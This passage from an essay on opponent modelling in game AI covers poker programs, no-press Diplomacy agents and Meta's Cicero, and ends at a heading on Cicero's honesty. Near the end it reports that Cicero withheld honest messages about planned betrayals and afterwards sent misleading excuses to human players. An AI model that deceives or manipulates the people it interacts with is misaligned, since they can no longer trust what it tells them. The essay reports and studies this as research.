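In his example, the opponent throws each option a third of the time. The program considers three strategies, with probabilities for rock, paper and scissors of (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). Their average is exactly the true strategy, so a program that kept all three in equal proportion would have a perfect model. But Bayes' rule does not keep them equal. After t rounds, with t large, their weights are roughly in proportion to

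0.032^(t/3), 0.018^(t/3) and 0.030^(t/3),

where each base is the product of that strategy's three probabilities. After 300 rounds, the first strategy outweighs the third by more than 600 to one. The program becomes certain that the opponent throws rock only 20% of the time. Its best response is to throw scissors every round, expecting to earn 0.2. It actually earns nothing, and anyone who noticed could beat it every time.

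Ganzfried's own method searches all strategies, not just a sample. For each sequence r of the opponent's actions with a given card, let y_r be the probability that the opponent's strategy gives to that sequence. The method finds the values that maximise

Σ_r (α_r − 1) log y_r + Σ_t log Σ_{r ∈ O_t} q_r y_r.

The first term comes from the prior, and the numbers α_r determine the prior's shape. In the second term, O_t is the set of sequences consistent with the program's observations from hand t, and q_r weights each sequence by the probability of the deal. If every α_r is at least 1, any local maximum of the function is also a global maximum, so a standard hill-climbing algorithm finds the best answer.

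The method is consistent only if the program keeps making observations that together identify the opponent's strategy. Playing the best response to the current model doesn't guarantee this, as Vexbot's excessive folding illustrates. A program may have to call some bets at a loss to see the opponent's cards.

Ganzfried tested the method on three-card Kuhn poker against 100 randomly generated opponents, for 3,000 hands each. A player who knew each opponent's exact strategy would have earned $0.576 a hand with $1 bets. By the end, his method was earning $0.573 and the three sampling methods from *Bayes' Bluff* between $0.537 and $0.557. The equilibrium strategy that did best against each opponent earned $0.173. Nearly all of the gain came from modelling the opponent, and consistency added about 2 to 4 cents a hand. Consistency might matter more in a larger game, where a small sample of strategies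 is less likely to contain one close to the truth.

### Choosing from prepared responses

Two-player hold'em with fixed bet sizes has about 3.19 × 10¹⁴ situations that a player can distinguish, so a program cannot realistically estimate what an opponent does in each one within a match. A best response to a slightly wrong model can also lose badly. In *Online Implicit Agent Modelling*, Bard, Johanson and colleagues (2013) avoid both problems by preparing a small set of responses in advance and learning only which of them is winning. This is the deliberate kind of implicit model that Albrecht and Stone describe.

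The preparation did use explicit models. The researchers had at least 8.4 million hands from each of 13 programs in the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition. For each program, they counted how often it took each action in a simplified set of situations, then set up a modified game. In that game, the imagined opponent must follow the recorded frequencies with some probability, which is higher in situations with more data, and is otherwise free to play as well as it can. Solving the modified game with CFR gives a response that profits from well-documented habits but plays cautiously elsewhere. The researchers tuned each response to an exploitability of about 100 mbb per hand. They then picked four responses one at a time, each time adding the one that most improved the set.

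During a match, the program plays a mixture of the four responses. It weights response i in proportion to exp(ηGᵢ), where Gᵢ is an estimate of what that response would have won so far and η controls how fast the weights change. These four estimates are the program's whole model of the opponent during play. One hand can update all of them, because the program can calculate how each response would have fared with the same betting, and even with different private cards. No weight falls below 2%, so the program always has some chance of taking the actions it needs for these estimates.

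Bard and colleagues first tested the program against imitations of the four competitors it had responses for. It won 733 mbb per hand, compared with 369 for an equilibrium strategy and 606 for the best of the four responses used alone. They then entered it in a rerun of the 2011 competition, where it averaged 317 ± 5 mbb per hand and would have finished ahead of the original winner, Calamari, which averaged 277 ± 4. None of the prepared responses targeted the 2011 programs, though at least four entrants had the same names as programs from 2010 and may have played similarly. A version with more responses did slightly worse, at 290 ± 11, because it had more of them to try before settling on a good one.

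### Networks that learn what to look for

A neural network can learn how to adjust to different opponents without being given ready-made responses. *Opponent Modeling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (He, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2016) tested this on a simple football game and on quiz bowl, where contestants can interrupt a question as soon as they think they know the answer. They gained 10 points for a correct answer and lost 5 for a wrong one. The quiz opponents were recordings of real people, drawn from 3,610 users of an online quiz site and an earlier dataset.

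The network received three facts about its opponent: how many questions that person had answered, how early they usually buzzed in and how often they were wrong. One part of the network turned these facts into weights w₁, w₂, w₃. Three other parts, called experts, each estimated the value Qᵢ of buzzing or waiting, and the network acted on the weighted sum

Q = w₁Q₁ + w₂Q₂ + w₃Q₃.

The researchers trained it only to score points, so it had to discover for itself what a cautious or a hasty opponent implied.

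He and colleagues' network averaged 1.29 points a question, compared with 0.95 for a network that treated the opponent as part of the environment. The difference was largest against people who usually waited until the last quarter of the question to buzz. The network gained 0.56 points a question against them, while the comparison network lost 1.01, partly because it more often buzzed too early and answered wrongly. When the researchers also trained their network to predict when the opponent would buzz, its average fell to 1.00. The same training raised the average of a simpler network without experts from 1.04 to 1.34. So training a network to predict the opponent's behavior is not always necessary, but it can help a network that has no built-in way of separating types of opponent.

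Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026), in *AlphaExploitem*, dropped the summary statistics as well. Their poker program, also named AlphaExploitem, takes in every action and revealed card from earlier hands against the same opponent. It processes them with a transformer, the type of network that language models use. One stage condenses each past hand into a list of numbers, and another combines these lists into a single list for the whole session. The program chooses its action based on this list and the current cards and betting. It was rewarded for winning chips and was not trained to predict its opponent, so any model it has of the opponent is implicit.

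The training opponents included strong and weak earlier versions of the program, along with players that the researchers wrote by hand. Leduc had eight hand-written players based on stereotypes familiar to poker players, such as the "maniac", which raises 95% of the time, and the "calling station", which calls every bet. The researchers kept another twelve for testing. The table gives average winnings in big blinds per hand. The last column shows the most a player could win by knowing each opponent's strategy, averaged over the opponents.

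| Leduc opponents | Equilibrium strategy | AlphaExploitem, past hands hidden | AlphaExploitem, past hands visible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight used in training | 0.41 | 0.54 | 1.10 | 1.53 |
| Twelve new ones | 0.53 | 0.52 | 1.16 | 1.92 |

Hiding the past hands works much like an intervention, except that it changes the input. Because the network is otherwise identical, the drop of about half shows that it uses what it has seen of the opponent. The gain was just as large against new opponents, which suggests that the program had not just memorised the eight training opponents. In Kuhn poker, the same comparison gave 0.38 with past hands and 0.09 without them against the training opponents, and 0.10 with them and 0.03 without them against new ones.

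Against an equilibrium strategy, AlphaExploitem ended training slightly below breaking even. This is weak evidence that it is safe from exploitation, because even a highly exploitable strategy can break even against an equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, always throwing paper breaks even against an opponent who plays each move a third of the time, although it is as exploitable as a strategy can be. The result therefore leaves open how much AlphaExploitem would lose to someone who played like a maniac for 50 hands and then changed. Nearly all of the handwritten opponents kept to a fixed strategy.

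*StratFormer* (2026) describes a similar program that first learned to model its opponents and then to exploit them. In Leduc, it won an average of 0.106 big blinds a hand more than an equilibrium program, and gave up 0.05 against equilibrium play. It also lost to opponents who called too often, which is a well-known weakness. Its designers concluded that the program needs an accurate model of its opponent and also has to learn which counter-strategy works against each weakness.

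### How much the models contain about people

These programs model their opponents much more fully than Pluribus did, but they contain little that is specific to humans. Southey and colleagues drew their opponents from a prior, and Bard and colleagues used competition programs. Bayes' rule and the four running totals would work the same way against any opponent. A program that faced a person would start with no information about how people in general play and would gain some about that person as they played.

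The prior is the natural place for knowledge about human players. Someone playing 200 hands reveals only a small part of their strategy, and the program has to fill in the rest with assumptions about which habits go together. The expert's ten parameters for Texas hold'em supplied such assumptions, so they probably contained some knowledge of human players, although the researchers tested them only on simulated ones. Southey and colleagues suggested learning better priors from records of human games. AlphaExploitem's handwritten opponents are another indirect source, since they are based on stereotypes that poker players invented to describe one another. But the maniac raises 95% of the time regardless of its cards, which an overly aggressive person does not do, so the program could beat it without learning anything subtle about human aggression.

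He et al. came closest to testing a model on people. Their quiz-playing network learned from human contestants and did better on new questions when it took the opponent's record into account. But the contestants' play was recorded, so they could not respond to the network's timing. The three facts the network used about each opponent could also describe a quiz program, and the researchers did not compare people with programs of similar skill. The result shows that information about individual people is useful, but not that the network learned anything distinctively human.

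### Language models at the table

Language models, by contrast, learn from human text that probably describes the same stereotypes Murgoci and colleagues wrote by hand. It is unclear whether they keep track of the particular opponent they are playing.

Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Game Arena*, gave ten models unusually favourable conditions for learning how an opponent plays. The models, all current in February 2026, played 900,000 hands of two-player no-limit hold'em against each other. They met in blocks of 100 hands and could see the full record of earlier hands. Both players' cards were shown after every hand, even after a fold, which removed the main obstacle that Southey and Ganzfried faced. The models were instructed to play an equilibrium strategy by default and depart from it only to exploit the opponent's tendencies.

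OpenAI's GPT-5.2 won the most, at 466 mbb per hand, and was ahead of every other model. But a model with a good fixed strategy would also win, so the win rates can't show how much it adapted. xAI's Grok 4 came third overall and won 90% of its matches against the weakest model, but had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents. It also re-raised 57% of the time when an opponent opened with a raise, far more than any other model. It may have detected weak opponents and attacked them, or it may have played aggressively against everyone and won most from the opponents that handled it badly. Hiding the earlier hands, as Murgoci and colleagues did, would help to separate these explanations.

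Lin and Hou (2026), in *Readable Minds*, looked for opponent models more directly. They had three copies of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet play 100-hand sessions against one another. In half of the 20 sessions, the players could keep written notes between hands. These players soon wrote about one another, first using labels such as "aggressive" and later predicting what a player would do in a given situation. Some notes described what an opponent had worked out about the writer. Lin and Hou found no opponent modelling in the sessions without notes, and they conclude that memory is necessary for it. But their scoring relied on the notes, and they had told players in the other sessions not to write any, so those players could have adjusted to their opponents without the scoring detecting it.

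The notes were also not very accurate. Of 56 labels, 55.4% correctly described how an opponent differed from the rest of the table, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. The more emphatic labels did tend to go to players who stood out (a correlation of 0.36). Players with notes followed a standard cautious style in 67% of their opening decisions, compared with 79% for players without notes. All three players were the same model, so there may have been few stable differences to find, and a table of different models or of people would be a fairer test.

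A language model may also hold more information about its opponent than it writes down. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compares language models' written statements about their opponents with what linear probes can read from their activations. In a variant of Kuhn poker, the probes identified the opponent's hidden card better than the models' statements did. A probe for the opponent's strategy adds little evidence, because strategy is close to a count of past actions and a simpler baseline did nearly as well. A probe for the opponent's type did better than the baseline, which stayed near chance. This is stronger evidence that the network had inferred something about the opponent.

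*How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) reports "knowing-doing gaps", where a model's action doesn't match its own reasoning, as well as factual mistakes and a reliance on rules of thumb. A language model with such a gap could describe an opponent's weakness correctly and then fail to exploit it, much as *StratFormer* lost to players who called too often. The language models in these experiments played only against other programs, so it is unclear whether their reading gives them a particular advantage against people.

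## Diplomacy without messages: where self-play fails against people

A poker program can win while treating every other player as an opponent. That doesn't work in Diplomacy, a board game in which players rarely get far without help from their rivals.

Diplomacy has seven players, each commanding a European power of the early 20th century. The map has 75 provinces, 34 of which contain supply centres, and a player wins by controlling 18 centres. Each centre maintains one army or fleet. Every turn, all players write orders for their units in secret and reveal them at the same time. A unit can hold, move to a neighbouring province, support another unit or, if it is a fleet, carry an army across water. All units are equally strong, so an attack on an occupied province usually fails unless another unit supports it, and that unit can belong to a different player. The support order has to match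 the move exactly. An army in Marseille can support an army in Paris moving to Burgundy, but if the army in Paris goes anywhere else, the support has no effect.

In no-press Diplomacy, also known as gunboat, players cannot send messages, so they communicate through their orders (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, *No Press Diplomacy*, 2019). A player can propose an alliance by supporting another player's unit, or declare war by massing units on a border.

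Many games end in a draw. Researchers usually score these by squaring each player's number of centres and dividing by the sum of everyone's squares. Seven equally good players average 1/7, or 14.3%, which is the baseline for the scores that follow.

### Why self-play can settle on the wrong convention

As in six-player poker, an equilibrium strategy carries no guarantee here, and Diplomacy also gives allies something to coordinate on.

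Suppose two allies can attack a target in the north or one in the south. If both pick the same target, the attack succeeds and each scores 1 point. Otherwise they get nothing. Both choosing north and both choosing south are equilibria, because in either case neither ally gains by switching alone. An agent whose self-play training has settled on south scores 1 point every time with its copies, and 0 with players who always choose north. More self-play won't help, since the copies already get the maximum score.

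Real positions contain many choices like this, such as which ally attacks and which supports. In a two-player zero-sum game, it doesn't matter which equilibrium training finds, because they all have the same value.

### Programs built from human games

DipNet, the first deep-learning program for Diplomacy, started as a behavioural clone. Paquette and colleagues trained it on about 156,000 human games. Most came from versions with messages, but the dataset left the messages out. DipNet predicted a player's next order correctly 61.3% of the time when it was given the player's earlier orders for that turn, and 47.5% of the time when it had to rely on its own predictions of them.

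The researchers then trained a copy of DipNet further by self-play. This changed how it cooperated but hardly changed its overall rating. To measure cooperation, they counted how often players supported another player's unit and how often that support was effective, meaning the attack or defence would have failed without it.

| Players | Share of supports given to another player's unit | Share of those that were effective |
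|---|---|---|
| People, no messages | 14.7% | 7.7% |
| People, private messages | 14.4% | 23.6% |
| DipNet, cloned from people | 7.4% | 10.2% |
| DipNet after self-play | 9.1% | 5.3% |

Self-play made DipNet offer help more often, but the help had less effect. Programs controlled all seven powers in these games, so DipNet was not reacting to human partners. Among human players, help was three times as likely to matter when they could talk, which shows how hard it is to coordinate through orders alone.

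*Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy* (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) added search to a program trained on human games. Its agent, SearchBot, uses one network trained on such games to propose likely actions for every player and another to estimate the outcomes. It then uses regret matching, the rule behind Libratus and Pluribus, to find an approximate equilibrium for the current turn. Human games therefore determine which actions the search considers, but the search can favour an action that people seldom choose.

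### DORA learns without human games

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent, DORA, without any human data. DORA has one network that proposes actions and another that estimates each player's final score. On each turn of a self-play game, DORA samples actions for every player from its proposals, keeps the most likely ones and finds an approximate equilibrium among them. It plays that equilibrium and trains both networks on the result, so its proposals and estimates improve together.

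A player often has more than 10²⁰ possible actions in a turn, so the proposals can easily miss a good one. In one game, people quickly found a set of orders that the program had not considered and that crushed its army. Only two of the opponent's roughly 4 million possible actions would have crushed it. To find such actions, DORA varies promising ones by changing the orders of units near a randomly chosen place on the map. If the best variation would beat the current equilibrium by enough, DORA adds it to the list and recalculates the equilibrium.

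Bakhtin and colleagues first tested DORA on a popular two-player variant, France against Austria, which keeps the full map and rules. Five leading players, including webDiplomacy's top-ranked player, played 26 games against it after as much practice as they wanted. DORA won all 13 games as Austria and averaged 73% as France, the harder side. It averaged 87% overall, or 78% after a correction for luck.

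DORA was still far from an equilibrium in this variant. A program that the researchers trained to beat it won about 86% of the time, even when DORA searched for extra actions during play. Beating the best people evidently didn't require an unexploitable strategy. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar success in an online war game. Its agent learned without human demonstrations and held the top of the game's public two-player ladder for two months.

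With seven players, the results were very different. The researchers placed one copy of an agent among six copies of another. HumanDNVI-NPU, in the last row and column, is a version of the self-play agent whose training started from human games.

| Lone agent | Among six DipNets | Among six SearchBots | Among six DORAs | Among six HumanDNVI-NPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | 49.4% | – | 1.1% | 0.5% |
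| DORA | 22.8% | 11.0% | – | 2.2% |
| HumanDNVI-NPU | 45.6% | 36.3% | 3.2% | – |

DORA scored below par among six SearchBots, but a lone SearchBot did far worse among six DORAs. These scores make more sense if each agent depends on partners that share its conventions than if one is simply stronger, because the stronger agent should have done well even when playing alone against six copies of the other.

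Bakhtin and colleagues got stronger evidence by training DORA a second time from a different random start. One copy of the original scored 7.5% against six copies of the new version, and one copy of the new version scored 3.2% against six originals. Both versions were trained by the same method, without any information about people. DORA's difficulty therefore extends beyond human players, probably to any group that has settled on different conventions.

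HumanDNVI-NPU shows how much a little human data can help. It started with networks trained on human games and then learned by self-play, but a fixed network trained to imitate people proposed the actions throughout training (NPU stands for "no proposal update"). The agent could learn which human-like actions worked best, but its practice partners always stayed close to what people might consider.

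After 100,000 training updates, the agent scored 34.3% among six SearchBots when the proposals were fixed, but only 20.5% when the researchers let them change during training. Longer training also lowered the score with fixed proposals, from 36.3% after 50,000 updates to 28.4% after 300,000. The agent was presumably getting better at playing with its copies while its play became less like everyone else's.

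The fixed human proposals helped only during training, though. In its actual games, HumanDNVI-NPU used proposals learned by self-play and scored 36.3%, while a version that kept the human proposals scored 25.7%.

### Pulling search towards human play

Restricting an agent's options is a crude way to keep it close to human play, because the search ignores how often people choose each option. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced piKL, a method that takes these frequencies into account. It penalizes the agent for departing from an anchor policy τ, which is trained to imitate human play.

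The charge is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the agent's probabilities π are from the anchor's:

D(π‖τ) = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/τ(a)).

This is zero if the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. Let Q(a) be the expected value of action a. The agent maximises

Σ π(a) Q(a) − λ D(π‖τ),

where λ sets the size of the penalty. The solution is

π*(a) = τ(a) exp(Q(a)/λ) / Z,

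where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, take the logarithm of this formula, which gives Q(a) = λ log π*(a) − λ log τ(a) + λ log Z. Substituting this for Q(a) in the quantity being maximised turns it into

λ log Z − λ D(π‖π*).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and equals zero only when π = π*, so π* is the best policy.

For example, if people choose a safe move worth 0 90% of the time and a bold move worth 1 10% of the time, then with λ = 1 the weights are 0.9 × 1 and 0.1 × e ≈ 0.27, so the agent plays safe with probability 0.77 and bold with probability 0.23. With λ = 0.2, the bold move's weight rises to 0.1 × e⁵ ≈ 14.8, and the probabilities become about 0.06 and 0.94. As λ decreases, the agent goes from nearly copying people to mostly choosing the higher-value move.

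If two actions have the same value, their exponential factors cancel, and the agent chooses between them in the same proportions as people do, whatever the value of λ. This matters for conventions, where several choices may be equally good in themselves and the agent needs to predict which one others will make.

In Diplomacy, the value of an action also depends on what everyone else does. PiKL therefore applies the formula to all seven players over many rounds. In each round it samples an action for every player, updates the average value of each alternative, and recalculates the policies.

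Jacob and colleagues tested piKL with human-trained networks for the proposals and values. With λ = 0.1, it predicted human orders about as well as the clone did and scored 1.4 times as much in games against six clones. With λ = 0.001, it was slightly stronger and better at predicting people than search with no penalty. In a mixed pool of eight agents, piKL averaged 32.9% and the equivalent search without a penalty averaged 31.3%, each with a standard error of 0.7 points. The gain was probably small because the human-trained networks already kept both agents close to human conventions.

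### Diplodocus and the human tournament

A small λ makes an agent strong, but it can also let copies of that agent settle on a convention of their own. In the example of the two allies, say people choose north 90% of the time. If both allies have λ = 0.1 and one of them always chooses south, the formula multiplies the other's odds of choosing south by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Both can then settle on south even though the anchor favors north.

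If one ally has λ = 1 instead, this can't happen. That ally still chooses north at least 77% of the time, because the worst case for north is the earlier example with λ = 1. The other ally, with λ = 0.1, then does best by choosing north, which it does more than 99.9% of the time. An agent can therefore seek value almost exclusively and still follow the human convention, as long as it assumes others are more attached to human habits.

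Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, used this idea in an agent called Diplodocus. Its training followed DORA's, but used a version of piKL instead of regret matching and kept the human anchor fixed throughout. In each round of the calculation, each player received a randomly drawn λ, as though some players stuck to habit and others looked for the best move. The researchers trained Diplodocus-High with λ drawn from 0.01 and 0.1, and Diplodocus-Low with λ drawn from 0.0001 and 0.1.

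These values are small because actions often differ only slightly in expected score. With λ = 0.1, an advantage of one percentage point in expected score raises an action's odds of being chosen over another by only about 11%. With λ = 0.0001, the same advantage outweighs almost any human preference. In its actual games, Diplodocus assumed that the other players' λ was between 0.0001 and 0.1. It chose its own orders with λ = 0.0001, except on the first turn, when it used a larger λ to make its openings more varied and more like people's.

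The researchers then ran a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one agent, and the people knew an agent was playing but not which player it was. The organisers paid them by the hour, not by results, to discourage collusion. The four agents were DORA, BRBot and the two versions of Diplodocus. BRBot had trained only to do as well as possible against clones of human players. The ranking covers the 43 participants, including agents, who played at least five games.

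| Agent | Rank | Average score | Standard error | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 27% | 4 points | 50 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 26% | 4 points | 50 |
| BRBot | 6 | 23% | 4 points | 50 |
| DORA | 32 | 13% | 3 points | 50 |

The person ranked second averaged 25% over 13 games, so the tournament doesn't establish that Diplodocus is better than the best people. It also doesn't clearly separate Diplodocus from BRBot. The gap between Diplodocus-High and DORA is nearly three standard errors, which is unlikely to be luck. The contractor running the tournament ended many of the first 80 or so games earlier than planned, which was a flaw because the agents had trained for the intended schedule.

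DORA's 13% is close to par, so it was an ordinary player in this group. But the same method had beaten top human players in the two-player variant. Pluribus, which also trained without human data, won money from professionals at six-player poker, so the number of players alone doesn't explain the difference. A more likely reason is that Diplomacy requires cooperation.

Three expert players reviewed games from all four agents without knowing which was which. Each picked one of the two Diplodocus versions as the strongest agent and the one they would most like to work with, though they disagreed about which. One thought Diplodocus-Low exceptional, while another, who had seen different games, thought it very weak. One expert described Diplodocus-High as "a boring human, but a human nonetheless". All three criticised DORA for picking fights it couldn't win or alienating possible allies. BRBot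 constantly offered support, often to no purpose.

Diplodocus did not always follow human custom. The expert player Markus Zijlstra recalls in *AI Finds A Way* (2026) that it once moved into one of Austria's home centres early in the game, which players would often take as an act of war. The move fits with Diplodocus's very small λ, which lets it depart from custom if the expected gain is large enough. Zijlstra also credits Diplodocus with raising the level of skill possible in the no-press game.

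### Predicting people or sharing their conventions

Human data could have helped Diplodocus predict what the other six players would do, including their mistakes. It could also have helped just by steering self-play towards the conventions people use. An agent that predicts people well will also know their conventions, but an agent can follow those conventions and still predict individual moves poorly.

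HumanDNVI-NPU seems to have been such an agent. Jacob and colleagues found that it predicted 37.8% of human orders and DORA predicted 29.1%, both of which they considered poor. Yet HumanDNVI-NPU scored more than three times as much as DORA when each played against six SearchBots. Roughly restricting self-play to human-like actions was apparently enough to make the agent far more compatible with human-trained programs, even though it did not model people well. The two DORAs' failure to play together also suggests that conventions were the problem, since information about people could not have helped either of them.

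BRBot is a better test of prediction. It trained against clones of people, learning to score as high as it could against them. In the tournament, it scored 10 points more than DORA. But training against clones also teaches an agent which conventions they follow, so this result can't show how much of the gain came from anticipating mistakes.

Diplodocus instead predicts that people follow human habits but avoid most of the clone's blunders. Its designers think this is more accurate, and that BRBot had also become too specialised in beating the clone. In a separate test against a pool of eight programs, Diplodocus scored 28 to 29% and BRBot scored 18%. However, five of the eight used the same kind of search as Diplodocus, which may have given it an advantage.

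The evidence that conventions matter is stronger than the evidence that prediction does. Nobody has shown how much prediction helps an agent that already follows the right conventions, at least against people, because HumanDNVI-NPU did not play in the tournament. One expert's comments suggest that it would help. When DORA played Turkey, it repeatedly seemed to play as if Russia would not attack, and the expert thought it failed to allow for vindictiveness. An agent could make that mistake even if it matched every support order correctly.

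The human model in Diplodocus is explicit. Its designers trained a model to imitate human players and used it in both training and search, after agents without such a model had done badly. Diplodocus may also have an implicit model. Its value network learned to estimate final scores from games in which all the players were biased towards human play, so it probably learned something about how such players behave later in a game. Linear probes and interventions could test this, but the published evidence covers only the agent's play and its predictions.

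DORA is also a test of the disagreement between Kumar and Garrabrant, who emphasised the training environment, and Shah, who emphasised the task. DORA learned a human game in an environment without people and ended up with little information about how people play it, as Kumar and Garrabrant would expect. This doesn't refute Shah, because DORA's task in training was to win against copies of itself, and it was no better than average when the task changed to winning against people.

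### Language models still use the human anchor

More recent agents have replaced the specialised networks with language models, which contain information about people from their training text. Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *DipLLM*, trained one to choose orders for one unit at a time, so it picks from about 26 options instead of a vast number of combinations. In a pool of programs, it averaged 23.0%, compared with 20.8% for Cicero, Meta's agent for the version with messages, which played without them here. Neither used search in these games. The researchers estimate that DipLLM needed only 1.5% as much training data as Cicero.

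DipLLM's training relied on a dedicated human model, so this result doesn't show that language models can do without one. DipNet played the games that supplied the training data, and piKL evaluated the actions with DipNet as the human anchor. DipLLM then learned to reproduce the resulting policy. Before this training, the language model scored 9.9% against six DipNets, which is below par, and afterwards it scored 29.4%. What it had learned about people from general text was not enough to match models trained to imitate human players. Xu and colleagues tested DipLLM only against other programs, so its performance against people is unknown.

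*Co-Evolving LLM Decision and Skill Bank Agents for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026) describes COS-PLAY, a language-model agent that builds a store of reusable skills. In one example, it grew to six supply centres by repeatedly using one fleet to support another, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 stayed at five for 13 phases. Both fleets appear to have belonged to the same player, so the example shows coordination among one's own units rather than cooperation with another player. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that lets ordinary language models play the version with messages without special training.

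## Diplomacy with negotiation: Cicero and language-model players

In the full version of Diplomacy, players exchange private messages in pairs before they submit their orders, and their promises are not binding. An agent for this version must also follow the human conventions of language. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier experiments in which agents developed their own way of communicating through self-play. The agents did well at their tasks, but people could not interpret what they wrote.

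Cicero, the agent that Bakhtin and colleagues built at Meta, learned from people at nearly every stage. The researchers obtained 125,261 games from the website webDiplomacy, and 40,408 of these included dialogue, with almost 13 million messages in total. Cicero has a planning module much like that of Diplodocus and a language model trained first on internet text and then on the players' messages.

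### One turn, step by step

In one of the researchers' examples of how the parts work together, Cicero is playing France and fighting England, although both would do better to stop. Cicero has proposed a truce, and England accepts, offering to leave the English Channel if the French fleet returns to the North Atlantic.

Cicero first predicts what England will do. A behavioural clone uses the board, the recent orders and the two players' conversation to estimate how likely people in their positions are to give each set of orders. The clone is unreliable by itself because it may have learned accidental correlations between messages and orders. Cicero therefore uses it as the anchor policy for piKL, which assumes that players stay close to human habit but favour orders that benefit them. In this case, piKL predicts an 85% chance that England will withdraw to the North Sea.

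Cicero repeats the calculation for each of the other five players, using only the messages it has exchanged with that player. If Cicero and England were planning a joint attack on Germany, for example, Cicero should not predict Germany's orders as if Germany knew. The other players make plans in conversations that Cicero cannot see. To allow for this, Cicero draws 1,000 combinations of orders from its separate predictions and gives more weight to those that seem likely to go together, based on its self-play training.

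It then chooses its own orders, a, to maximise

u(a) + λ log τ(a).

u(a) is the expected value of orders a against the predicted play of everyone else, and τ(a) is the probability that a person in Cicero's place would give those orders after the same conversation. With λ = 0.003, the second term matters little. If people would choose one set of orders ten times as often as another, Cicero still prefers the rarer set when its expected value is more than 0.003 × ln 10 ≈ 0.007 higher, or 0.7 percentage points of the final score. Cicero uses a larger λ when it predicts other players, so it expects the conversation to influence their choices more than its own.

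Cicero next writes to England. It gives the dialogue model an intent, which is a set of orders for both the sender and the recipient. For its own half, Cicero uses the orders it currently plans to give. For England's half, it picks the orders that are best for Cicero from those England is reasonably likely to give. The dialogue model then writes candidate messages to match the intent. Some filters remove nonsense, and one removes messages that contradict the intent. Another recalculates what all the players would do after reading a message, and rejects the message if Cicero's plan would then be worth less.

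Cicero recalculates its plan every time it sends or receives a message and submits the latest version when time runs out. In this example it moves its fleet back as agreed and starts to pull its armies away from the coast. If England had replied that it couldn't trust France, Cicero would have predicted an attack with about 90% probability and attacked Edinburgh. If England had asked France to move its armies out of Kiel and Holland, Cicero would have withdrawn the fleet but kept the armies in place, because moving them would have left it too exposed.

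Cicero discounts a promise only to the extent that the other player would gain by breaking it. It does not try to detect lies during play. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) describes a later system that uses a reward model from Cicero to flag proposals likely to be deceptive.

### How the dialogue model learned to match words to orders

To train the dialogue model, the researchers had to label each human message with an intent. The orders the two players later gave were unreliable labels because some players lie and others change their minds. The researchers therefore trained a separate model to infer orders from conversations, using only cases where a lie detector classified the player as truthful. To label a message, they gave this model the conversation up to that message, followed by an invented message of agreement. In a small test, 97% of the resulting labels matched the content of the message,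 compared with 77% for a simpler method.

Expert players then rated messages written for 126 positions, before any filtering:

| Information given to the dialogue model | Consistent with the board | Consistent with the plan | Notably high quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 62% | 76% | 21% |
| Conversation and board | 84% | 83% | 29% |
| Conversation, board and intent | 87% | 93% | 37% |

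Giving the model access to the board did the most to stop it from writing about impossible situations. Giving it the intent brought its messages closer to Cicero's plan and made it better at predicting what people had written.

### The online league

Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous league on webDiplomacy, against 82 people. Its average score was 25.8%, and its opponents' was 12.4%. The seven scores in a game add up to 100%, so the second figure follows from the first, and it is more useful to compare Cicero's score with an equal share, 14.3%. Cicero ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five. It also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants.

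Nobody told the players when a game included an AI agent, and no message during the games suggested that anyone had noticed, though one person mentioned a suspicion in a chat after a game. The league allowed only five minutes for each round of negotiation, and Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that this helped hide Cicero's mistakes, since people in a hurry make similar ones.

The league shows that the whole system worked in games with people, but not which parts it needed. No version of Cicero without human data took part. The best evidence that Cicero needed such data is still DORA's ordinary result in Diplomacy without messages.

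### What Cicero picked up from human chat

Most of the human modelling in Cicero is explicit. The designers built one component to predict orders from conversations, another to infer what a message meant and a third to imitate people's plans for later turns. The dialogue model also had the explicit target of reproducing the messages that people wrote.

Cicero's self-play games included no conversations because simulating them would have taken an enormous amount of computation. But the human players in the training data had often agreed their moves in advance, so their orders fitted together. A network that imitated the orders of all seven players jointly could therefore reproduce much of this coordination without reading any messages. Cicero's designers noticed this and used the network as the anchor for self-play.

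The dialogue model also picked up habits nobody had asked for. In *AI Finds A Way*, Markus Zijlstra, the expert player who commented on Diplodocus and helped to develop Cicero, says that when Cicero planned to betray a player or do something that would annoy them, the dialogue model produced messages that were honest about the plan. The filter rejected all of them because sending them would have hurt Cicero's position, so Cicero went silent. If it was still working with the player on the next turn, it quite often opened with an excuse such as "Sorry, I didn't see your message in time". Zijlstra presumes that the model learned this from human players, who often write something similar after a silence. The excuse worked surprisingly well, as long as Cicero did not use it repeatedly on the same person.

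No part of Cicero planned this sequence. The planning module chose the orders, the filter blocked its messages, which caused the silence, and the dialogue model then generated what people tend to write after a silence. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero did not model how its messages would affect a relationship over the course of a game. Cicero could still use a tactic for repairing relationships because the tactic was in its training data.

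### The dispute over Cicero's honesty

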